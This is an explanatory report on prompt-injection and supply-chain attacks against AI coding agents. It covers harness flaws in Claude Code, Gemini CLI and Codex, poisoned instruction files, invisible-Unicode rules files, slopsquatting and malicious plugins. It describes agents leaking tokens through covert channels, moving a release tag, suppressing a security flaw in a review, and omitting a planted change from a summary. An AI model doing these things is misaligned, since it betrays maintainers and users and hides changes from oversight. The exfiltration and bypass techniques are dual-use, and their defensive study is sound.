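Elad Meged of Novee Security, which develops automated security testing, targeted the harness in attacks he presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He had tested the attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, against the vendors' own repositories and default configurations. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in every case. In his view, the vulnerabilities were in what the harness trusted and in how one trusted step fed into the next.

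#### Anthropic's Claude Code

An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds of attack and repair over about three months. Each attack began with text that an outsider could put in an issue.

When someone mentions Claude in an issue, nobody is there to approve each command, so the default settings approved some in advance, including Git's push command. A guard ran 23 checks, many of them for punctuation that attackers use to attach a second command to an approved one. But the push command has an ordinary option that names a program to run. A push command with this option contained none of the forbidden punctuation, so the guard allowed it and Git ran the program. An attacker could use this to send the repository token, the model key and every other secret in the workflow out of the runner. Anthropic removed the push command and most other shell access.

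Claude Code also approved more than 40 other commands automatically because they only read files. A second, shorter list named the commands that were confined to the project's folder. Any approved command missing from that list could read files elsewhere on the runner, including the file where the operating system exposes environment variables. Anthropic replied that the folder restriction had never been a security barrier, and that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one in a reporting option that copied the results of tool calls into the workflow's summary. Anthropic blocked that route but did not change which files the commands could read.

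The last method of leaking secrets used download counts. Claude Code asks for permission before it fetches an unfamiliar web page, but it did not ask for about 98 approved sites, so that agents could read documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often each has been downloaded. The agent could encode a secret in the public download counts by fetching some of the attacker's files and not others. No data went to a server that the attacker controlled, and nothing appeared in a comment or log.

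MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the public record of this flaw, lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fixed version. Users with automatic updates already have it, according to the advisory in GitLab's database, but those who update manually have to install it.

#### Google's Gemini CLI

The agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository ran on every new issue, and the harness approved all its tool calls automatically. Google had removed the credentials from the process in which the agent ran commands, but they were still in the parent process on the same machine, where the agent could read them, much as Copilot had in Guan's test. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness checked the list only when it set up the tool, not when a command ran.

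An account with no privileges could therefore open one issue and obtain the workflow's secrets and write access to a repository with more than 100,000 GitHub stars. The configuration followed Google's advice for workflows that process untrusted input. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, Google also changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, although the change could break existing setups.

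#### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had split one of its issue workflows into two steps, a sensible precaution. A Codex agent without a GitHub token read and classified a stranger's issue. An ordinary program checked the classification, and a second Codex agent, which had a token, applied the label. Both agents worked in the same copy of the repository.

Codex loads an instruction file called AGENTS.md each time it starts. A planted issue could make the classifying agent write this file while still returning an acceptable classification. That classification passed the check, and the labelling agent then read the attacker's instructions as if they came from the project. The notes describe the classifying agent as having no tools, but it must have been able to write to the shared folder for the attack to work.

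The instructions carried over from one run of the agent to the next within a single job. On a GitHub-hosted runner, they would disappear with the machine unless something committed the file containing them. They could last longer on a machine that the maintainers reuse. In the date library, the triage and coding agents run in separate workflows on fresh runners, so the triage agent would have to push such a file to the repository, which the old permissive token setting allows, before the coding agent could load it.

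OpenAI put the two steps in separate jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files it protects. Underhill adds that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These changes fix OpenAI's workflow, but other projects that let several agents share a folder may still have the problem.

### Demonstrated, exploited and fixed

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. As of 23 June 2026, MITRE's record listed no known exploitation of the download-counter flaw, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when they became public. But outsiders have used an issue-reading agent in at least one real compromise, that of the coding tool Cline in February 2026.

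The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none happened, because stolen data leaves in comments, commits and page requests, which agents produce routinely. Guan notes that people rarely look at workflow logs, so a key printed there could go unnoticed.

Some of the same mistakes recur across products from different companies:

| Boundary that failed | Where it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
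| The agent's shell could read credentials held by another process | Copilot, Gemini CLI | Isolate the agent from processes that hold credentials |
| The harness approved a command without controlling what it could do | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Remove the command, or enforce the limit when it runs |
| The network rules allowed a site where outsiders can publish | Copilot, Claude Code | Approve narrower addresses and requests |
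| An agent loaded files that an earlier, less trusted agent could change | Codex | Give each agent a separate copy of the repository |

Rewriting the prompt wouldn't fix any of these problems. Even with an instruction not to read credentials, the agent still has access to them, and another attacker can try different wording.

Meged's description of prompt injection as mere delivery still goes a little too far. Every attack also needed the model to follow a stranger's instructions, and a refusal would have stopped that run. The Trail of Bits attack depended on this more than the others. Its script needed a loose firewall, but even without network access, a model following the attacker's instructions could still have written a vulnerability into the application. For attacks on the code itself, the remaining defences are the model's judgement and the maintainer's review.

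The better argument for repairing the harness is that a repair works whichever model is running and however the attacker phrases the request, as long as it addresses the right boundary. Help Net Security quotes Meged saying that each of Anthropic's patches closed a specific hole, and that he learned from each one where to look next. He prefers a design that checks an action again at the point where its result is used. For example, reading a file may be harmless until the harness publishes what the agent read.

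He advises teams to trace everything an agent can write or influence to whatever uses it next. In the date library, that includes the triage agent's labels, even though they seem to be its most harmless output. If the maintainers later set the coding agent to start on every issue labelled "bug", a stranger who can get the triage agent to apply that label can also start an agent that holds the publishing key.

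## Instruction files and other repository content that steer the agent

In Meged's attack on OpenAI's workflow, one agent wrote an AGENTS.md file and the next agent followed its instructions. An outsider may not need the first agent, because a pull request can contain such a file.

### How a stranger's file becomes the project's guidance

Instruction files save maintainers from repeating themselves. In the date library's file, the maintainers might explain how to run the tests and ask agents not to rename public functions. An agent that ignored these instructions would be less useful, so harnesses give the guidance more authority than the text an agent comes across during its task.

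According to Isbarov and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI looks for GEMINI.md and loads it as trusted project memory, while OpenAI's Codex searches the directory tree for AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. All three tools load their instruction file before the agent reads any of the pull request. They identify it by its name and location in the runner's copy of the repository, regardless of who wrote it.

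Suppose a stranger's pull request corrects a spelling mistake in the date library and also adds an instruction file. Suppose too that the review workflow fetches the contributor's version of the project, so that the agent can read the code around each change. The run then has four steps:

1. The checkout step copies the merge commit, including the new instruction file, onto the runner.
2. The harness finds the file where the maintainers' guidance would normally be and adds it to the prompt as guidance.
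3. The harness adds the review task and the text of the pull request.
4. The model reviews the change, following instructions from the person who proposed it.

A stranger can propose a change that adds an instruction file, or edits the project's existing one, and the agent may follow it before any maintainer has merged it. This breaks the boundary between the project's accepted files and proposed changes to them. A harness could restore that boundary by loading instruction files only from the default branch.

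The date library's actual review agent is safer than this, because it follows GitHub's rule about strangers' code and never fetches the fork. A stranger's instruction file reaches the model only as part of the changed lines it reviews. This protection ends if the maintainers use an older, pinned checkout step to fetch the whole proposed version for the agent.

### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run attacks in real GitHub workflows. For each run, the program creates a public repository, adds the workflow with its secrets, and plants the attack in an issue, a pull request or an instruction file. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject then records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers attacked only repositories they owned, so the results show what can happen in these configurations but don't establish that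 anyone has attacked a real project this way.

Most successful attacks leave a trace that a program can check, such as a token in a public comment. For attacks meant to keep a review from mentioning a flaw, a Gemini model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every agent, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. In 15 of them, the attack worked on at least one model. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result.

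The table counts the attacks that each model followed. The OpenAI models faced fewer attacks in text because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Attacks in issue or pull request text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
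| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but four of those six followed both attacks in an instruction file. A test that covered only pull request descriptions would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 look as safe as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

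The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the instruction-file attacks, while older ones didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, still followed both attacks. The researchers tried only two attacks per model, so they don't call the newer models' resistance a trend. They also can't say whether it comes from greater capability, different training or the vendor's own instructions to the model.

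One of two results not shown in the table involved Cline, whose workflow lets anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led Cline, running on GPT-4o mini, to list the names of the owner's private repositories. Restricting who can start the agent would have stopped this.

The other was a "denial of wallet" attack, which runs up the project's bill. It worked in all four providers' workflows, even against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker used a very long pull request description to ask the agent for a lot of work. The harness sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so the project pays for the same long text repeatedly. One such pull request cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. The attacker doesn't ask the model to break any rule, so training a model to reject suspicious instructions is unlikely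 to help much.

#### Would the attacks work from a fork?

The attacker in the study is an outside contributor working from a fork, but it is unclear how far the Claude and Codex results apply to that attacker. Both review workflows ran on `pull_request`, so GitHub's restrictions on forks would normally deny the agent a key for the model and permission to post a stolen credential in a comment. Isbarov and colleagues avoided this in the Gemini workflow by changing its trigger, but they don't explain how the other two would have obtained their keys. The Claude and Codex results apply more clearly to projects that give secrets to a run after fetching the contributor's files, and to pull requests from a branch inside the project.

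The researchers dropped another attack because of this kind of difference. It targeted a Claude workflow that repairs failed builds and pastes the error log into the prompt. From the repository owner's account, they opened a pull request that added a test whose failure message contained instructions disguised as deployment steps. In all five runs, Claude moved an existing release tag to unreviewed code, which anyone relying on that tag would then have received. When they tried again from an outside fork, the workflow never started because it checked for information that GitHub doesn't supply for forks. Someone with permission to push a branch could still have used the attack.

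### The same instruction in two places

Some of the experiments placed the same attack text in different locations. In one, the text told Google's agent to find its model key and include it in the review. The agent could get the key through the parent process, the same weakness that Meged used. The workflow allowed only a few commands for reading and printing text, but they were enough to carry out the instruction.

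The instruction failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five runs on each model when it was in GEMINI.md. The models were able to carry out the request in both cases, and the instruction's location determined whether they did.

Five runs give only a rough estimate. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43.4%, and one that succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 56.6%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

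The exact wording doesn't seem to explain the difference either. For two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each instruction and ran each version once. All ten versions of both attacks worked in CLAUDE.md, and none worked in a pull request's description.

Vendors may have trained models to follow a project's guidance and distrust strangers, which would explain this pattern. That training can work as intended and still not prevent the attack, because the harness presents the stranger's text as project guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 show that a model can still reject such text based on its content, but a model that distrusted every instruction file would be useless to the maintainers who write them.

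Vendors also keep adding places where instructions can appear. During the study by Isbarov and colleagues, the set of trusted files grew to include custom commands for Gemini CLI and custom tools for Claude Code Action, but they didn't test either as an attack route. A maintainer who protects only CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md may therefore leave other files unprotected when the next version of the harness starts loading them.

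### A reviewer told to ignore a flaw

In the second instruction-file attack, Claude overlooked a flawed comparison of secret values in a module meant to protect a web application against cross-site request forgery. In this kind of forgery, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser submit a form to another site where the visitor is logged in. The usual defence is to put a secret token in each genuine form and reject any submission without it.

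The module checked the token with an ordinary comparison, although a comment in the code described the check as constant-time, meaning that it takes equally long however much of a guess is right. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess that begins correctly may take slightly longer to reject. By timing many guesses, an attacker might recover the token one character at a time. Security code uses constant-time comparisons to prevent this.

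A section on review scope in the pull request's CLAUDE.md file left token comparisons to a separate security team. Claude reported the flaw in the module's token comparison when the file was absent, but with the file present it stated that the module handled token comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security.

A real project might well divide reviews between teams in this way, so the instruction doesn't look suspicious. It would be harmless if the maintainers had written it, but it is an attack because the author of the flawed code also wrote the reviewer's instructions.

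The logs of such a run would look normal, showing an agent that read a change and posted a comment. Isbarov and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of instruction-file attack to stop with workflow settings, because it succeeds when the reviewer fails to report a problem.

A weaker version of the attack put a fake audit notice in the pull request's description, with instructions for the reviewer to approve the change. This version worked on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not follow the notice, but it did follow the instruction file.

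Timing differences this small are hard to measure over the internet, so the flaw in the experiment would be of limited use to an attacker. A model might also refuse to overlook a more obvious flaw, and a maintainer still has to merge the code. But people use review agents partly to catch subtle mistakes they would miss, and a clean review gives them less reason to check the code again.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

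Instruction-file attacks also work outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues repeated the token theft and the review manipulation with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, where projects also accept pull requests. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md.

When the instructions were in the pull request's description instead, both attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the review manipulation in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent gave the description the same authority as the project's guidance, but they didn't inspect the agent to confirm this.

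They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results don't test GitLab's own AI product. The results do show that a model's resistance to a stranger's description on one platform may not carry over to another.

### Rules files that developers adopt

Developers' own agents load instruction files too. An attacker can reach these agents without getting a pull request accepted, because developers often copy instruction files from templates and public collections. In March 2025, Pillar Security, an AI security company, described an attack of this kind called the Rules File Backdoor. It targeted GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, whose instruction files are often called rules files.

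According to Isbarov and colleagues, the attack hid instructions using Unicode characters that are invisible or change the direction of text. A developer can read every visible word in the file without seeing what the model will receive, so even a careful reviewer can miss the instructions. A hidden comment in a GitHub issue is easier to detect, because anyone can find it by opening the source. Software that reveals or removes such characters would expose the hidden text, but it wouldn't help with a visible instruction that merely sounds reasonable.

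In September 2025, Liu and colleagues built a test suite called AIShellJack from the same idea. It contains 314 attack instructions based on 70 techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added these instructions to Cursor rules files from a public collection and tested them on Cursor and Copilot. In the highest result reported for these tools, 84% of attempts to make the agent run a malicious command succeeded. Both products may behave differently now. The 84% figure isn't comparable with GitInject's results, which come from unattended workflows and count attacks instead of attempts.

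A rules file can also appear without the developer adding it. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found that a compromised package could write one for Codex. The package checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and then created an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention the change in its pull request summary.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added little to the existing risk from a compromised package. That is fair as far as the risk to the machine goes, since the package was already running code on it and could have changed the program directly. But the attack also makes the change harder for maintainers to catch in review, because the agent includes it with the work they asked for, and the summary doesn't mention it. A project could prevent this by making its instruction files read-only while the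 agent works.

### A setup error with a convenient fix

An attack on a developer's agent may not need an instruction file. In one such attack, researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) used a repository with ordinary setup instructions and an error message. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) attributes the attack to a combination of trusted instructions, routine error handling and an agent that acts automatically.

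Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a developer asks Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project. The agent follows the README and uses a Python package, which fails the first time because nobody has initialised it. The error message includes a command that will fix this, and Claude Code runs it. The command starts a script that fetches a text record from the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and runs the record's contents. Because the attacker controls the record, this gives them a live command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files and keys.

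The record's contents never appear in the repository, so scanning the project's files won't reveal them. SecurityWeek adds that the attacker can change the record at any time. The attacker could therefore keep the record harmless while people examine the repository, then change it to attack later visitors.

The repository contains a script that downloads text from a stranger and runs it, so Help Net Security's description of the repository as having no malicious code is misleading. Anyone who read the script closely could see the danger, but Claude Code could follow the error message without reading it.

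The 0DIN researchers recommend that agents show what a command will do when it runs, instead of judging only the command. That would help a developer who is watching, but the agent would have to trace the script all the way to the record, and the attacker could change the record between the check and the run. Developers can protect themselves more reliably by setting up unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine that holds none of their credentials. The attacker would still get a command line there, but would have much less to steal.

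Agents that look for security flaws face the same danger. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, built an attack on Claude Code and Codex that needed only a request to assess an open-source library, which a developer might reasonably make before trusting the library. Prompt injection then led the agent to run the attacker's code. The targeted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were newer than most of those in GitInject.

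### One model, different harnesses

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, a team of academic security researchers, demonstrated an attack called Ghostcommit that hides malicious instructions in an image. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), a pull request adds the image and an AGENTS.md file that tells agents to read the image. A person reviewing the change is likely to read the text and skip the image.

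If a maintainer merges the pull request, the attack begins when someone gives an agent an ordinary task. The agent loads AGENTS.md, reads the image and follows its instructions to open files that contain secrets. It copies the secrets into the source code in a disguised form, which automatic scanners may not recognise. In a public project, the attacker can read them there once the agent's work is published. Loading instruction files only from the default branch wouldn't stop this attack, because the merge puts the file there. The maintainers would have to catch the file in review or keep secrets where the agent can't read them.

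The researchers also tried the same model in several harnesses. In Cursor and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, Claude Sonnet read the image and wrote the secrets into the code. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the same convention and refused, saying that exfiltrating secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model they tested.

Malwarebytes reports that the harness affected the outcome more than the model did. A harness controls which files to load, how to present them and what general instructions the model receives. Any of these could account for the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate which one did.

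It doesn't make Claude Code safe from instruction files either. In GitInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed both attacks in CLAUDE.md while running in Anthropic's own workflow, but Claude Opus 4.7 resisted them there. Changing the model altered the result in GitInject, as changing the harness did in the other study. If the date library's maintainers choose an agent because its model did well in a published test, they also need to know which harness the testers used.

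## Packages, plugins and skills the agent chooses or installs

Coding agents also install software that strangers wrote. Suppose a maintainer of the date library asks the coding agent to add support for time zones, and the agent decides to use an existing package, a bundle of code that someone else has published. Adding it takes four steps:

1. The model names the package, and often a version, in an install command or in a manifest, the file that lists what a project depends on.
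2. The package manager looks up the name in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and downloads whatever it finds there.
3. If the package has an install script, the package manager runs it with the agent's access to files, credentials and the network.
4. The agent reads the package's documentation and error messages to work out how to use it.

In the date library, an install script could read the publishing key the maintainers left in the coding agent's workflow. Adding a package therefore gives its author some of the agent's authority and also puts the author's text into the agent's prompt. In the 0DIN demonstration, an error message from a package was enough to make Claude Code run an attacker's command.

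*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) uses the term "install gap" for the lack of any check between reading a package's name in documentation and running its code. The gap existed before coding agents, but a developer installing a package by hand might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address. When an agent works unattended, no person reviews the command before it runs. Agents also install packages often. Bloom Security, a security company, found two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, not counting the further packages that each one brings in, according to Adebayo (2026) in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*.

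### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names, publishes malware under it and waits for a model to recommend it again. This isn't prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to get any text into the model's context.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 two sets of programming questions, one from Stack Overflow and one written by a model, and collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Across all the models, 19.7% of the recommended packages didn't exist, as *PackMonitor* (2026) reports. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

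Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named didn't exist. The best commercial model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.6%, so the best models had barely improved. Unlike the open models in the earlier study, DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, did no worse than the others. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

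All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several vendors' models. The registries block some of these names, and four belong to a section of npm where outsiders can't publish.

Churilov then checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names (roughly 1%) had a new package, and at least one of those packages contained malware. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from using them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found "hundreds" of empty packages whose names were reserved for future attacks, but an empty package is weak evidence of what its owner intends.

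Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident, which let him test whether publication attracts attackers. He compared the listed names with invented names that weren't on the list and found no sign that it does, although his sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

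### What a registry lookup catches

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can search the registry before it chooses a package, which he notes could eliminate invented names. He didn't test this, and a model that can search may not do so.

An agent that searches first and picks from the results has less need to invent a package name. If it invents a name and then tries to install it, the lookup fails only when nobody has registered that name, which is harmless because there is nothing to install. If an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the installation goes ahead.

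*Names Can Hurt* (2026) shows why checking that a package exists isn't enough. In tests of small models that run on a user's own computer, half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. This share may not apply to larger models, or to everyday requests, since the test prompts included deliberate bait. Churilov's method would have missed such names because he counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it. His figure of 1% therefore covers new registrations and leaves out any malicious packages that already existed.

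A better check would cover a package's age, its publisher and how many projects use it. None of these is conclusive, since a new package can be legitimate and an attacker can inflate a download count.

Agents can also invent names for the add-ons they try to install. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes registering skills under names that personal AI assistants were likely to invent, and running code through three assistants already in public use.

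### The chance of a bad install

For a bad install to happen this way, the model has to invent a name, an attacker has to have registered that name, and the agent has to install the package without an effective check. The overall chance is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(bad install) = P(invented) × P(registered by an attacker, given invented) × P(installed unchecked, given invented and registered)

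The table shows three illustrative cases. The 4% comes from the middle of Churilov's range, and the 0.04% and 1% come from his count of registrations. The 10% and 50% are made up for the example, because nobody seems to have measured either.

| Assumption about attackers | Name invented | Registered by an attacker | Installed unchecked | Bad installs per 100,000 packages named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
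| Only the registration known to contain malware was an attack | 4% | 0.04% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Every new registration was an attack | 4% | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| Attackers hold the names behind a tenth of all invented mentions | 4% | 10% | 50% | 200 |

If the date library's agent names 20 new packages a year, the middle row implies one bad install every 250 years. A company whose agents name 100,000 packages a year would expect 20 bad installs a year.

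The last row is more plausible than it may look, because models repeat some invented names far more often than others. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names are less than 5% of the distinct invented names but account for 42% of the mentions. Attackers would choose the common names, so the names they hold could make up a much larger share of mentions than of distinct names.

The chance of an unchecked install also has to be measured with invented names that are registered, as an attacker's would be. In a test where none is registered, an agent might notice nearly every invented name only because each installation fails. That result wouldn't show how the agent handles a name that an attacker has registered.

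### Outdated and vulnerable versions

An agent can choose a genuine package but install a vulnerable version of it. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to the dependencies of popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Fixing more than a third of these choices required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, compared with 13% of people's.

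The agents' pull requests also introduced slightly more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people's fixed about three times as many as they introduced. But human pull requests changed almost ten dependencies on average and the agents' changed fewer than two, which suggests that people were doing more of the large routine updates that remove old vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as context and don't claim a fair comparison.

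Agents often choose an old version of a package because they learned it in training. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that called for a package without naming one, and ran each task three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package. OpenCode, another coding agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 39%.

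Most of these cases involved components for GitHub workflows. GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the latest version, so both agents wrote the version from memory, and it was out of date every time. Excluding these tasks, the shares fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that fetch the latest release or wrote a version range that included it.

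In one example, an agent wrote a workflow that used version 4 of GitHub's checkout step when version 7 was current. Version 4 saves the repository token where one of GitInject's attacks found it. An agent that writes a workflow from memory can therefore reintroduce a weakness that GitHub has since reduced.

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately, for instance to keep a project working with an old version of Java. The study's figures measure how often agents choose outdated versions. Only Singla and colleagues measured known vulnerabilities.

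#### A correction that looks like an attack

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to catch these mistakes. It uses a hook, a program that the harness runs at a set point in the agent's loop. Before the agent can save a manifest, YUL looks up each package in the registry. If a version is outdated or a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the model what to fix. In 91 of the 96 runs where the agent first chose an outdated version, it ended up with the latest one.

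DeepSeek sometimes mistook YUL's message for a prompt injection. The suggested versions were newer than its training data, and in one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". OpenCode had also presented the message as an error from the file-writing tool, without saying where it came from. Opus accepted the same suggestions because Claude Code labels such messages as hook feedback and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. DeepSeek's suspicion led it to reject a correct security fix, though it would have been useful if a stranger had written the message.

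The researchers also simulated an injection by asking Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the change. The block didn't rely on the model's judgement, but it worked only because the package name was unregistered. YUL would have accepted the latest release of an attacker's package.

### Documentation that chooses the package

An attacker who can edit a project's setup instructions can direct an agent to an unsafe package without relying on a model's mistake. Bagmar and Saraf changed such instructions to send agents to a package with a misspelled name, a version with known flaws or an untrusted registry. This is indirect prompt injection, even though the text looks like normal documentation and the user may have asked the agent to follow it.

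The agents detected bad package names far more often than untrusted registries, and they installed from those registries almost every time. A model may recognise a misspelling of a popular package, but many companies run private registries, so an unfamiliar address can look ordinary. The safest fix is to set the permitted registries outside the repository, where neither the documentation nor the agent can change them.

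A bad recommendation can also come from a hijacked agent session. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an AI coding session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious PyPI package that stole GitHub tokens and source code once installed. The attacker then released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread to about 100 internal repositories. Hijacking a session doesn't require prompt injection, and the package was ordinary malware.

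Trent adds that related malware has planted hooks in Claude Code's settings so that the malware runs whenever a session starts. The hooks can remain after someone removes the package, so a team that finds a malicious package on a developer's machine also needs to check the agent's configuration.

### Plugins and skills

A plugin adds tools or other functions to an agent. A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers share both through GitHub and online marketplaces.

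Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. An attacker can use an add-on's code to run malware directly, or use its text to instruct the model to read private files or send data out. The second method is prompt injection from a source the user has chosen to trust. Trent describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers used malicious skills to instruct agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys.

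Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem, a category that included exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The two studies covered different collections, but carelessly written skills seem to be much more common than malicious ones.

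#### Plugin4Shell

A plugin can become malicious after it passes review. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin the plugin to the reviewed version using its Git commit hash, a string calculated from the contents. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI enforced these pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code.

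Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a new version, the substituted code could reach existing users without any action from them. The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had taken over the author's repository. AIR reports that such takeovers had affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents.

In Plugin4Shell, the harness fetches the wrong code whatever the model does, so the flaw isn't prompt injection. To fix it, the harness must compare the commit on disk with the pinned hash before running anything. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When AIR published its findings, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had retired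 Gemini CLI and did not plan to fix it.

According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform already rejects the misleading branch names that the attack on Copilot needs. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot can also install them from other sites, some of which allow such names. AIR, which sells its own marketplace for add-ons, says that its customers weren't affected. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but two of the vendors confirmed the technical finding by changing their products.

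#### TrojanPony

In November 2026 AIR described a campaign it calls TrojanPony. From late July, an attacker had published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the copies worked like the originals but contained a hidden Windows program. One copy ran the program during installation, and another ran it each time someone used the tool. The program installed a trojan that could download more components to steal passwords.

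This was ordinary malware, so the skills' text didn't have to mislead the model. Once the program ran, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have given no protection.

AIR found 487 affected repositories on GitHub, 413 of them copies of the fake skills. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that this number counts repositories, so it doesn't show how many computers the trojan infected. The attacker also made the fakes look popular. Five had a total of 2,482 GitHub stars, and AIR thinks the attacker probably bought most of them.

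One fake was still listed in the skills.sh directory on 29 November with passing results from three security scanners. Clubic adds that Trail of Bits got past the same three scanners in June with simple techniques. A passing scan can be one reason to consider a skill, but it can't replace checking whether the original author published it.

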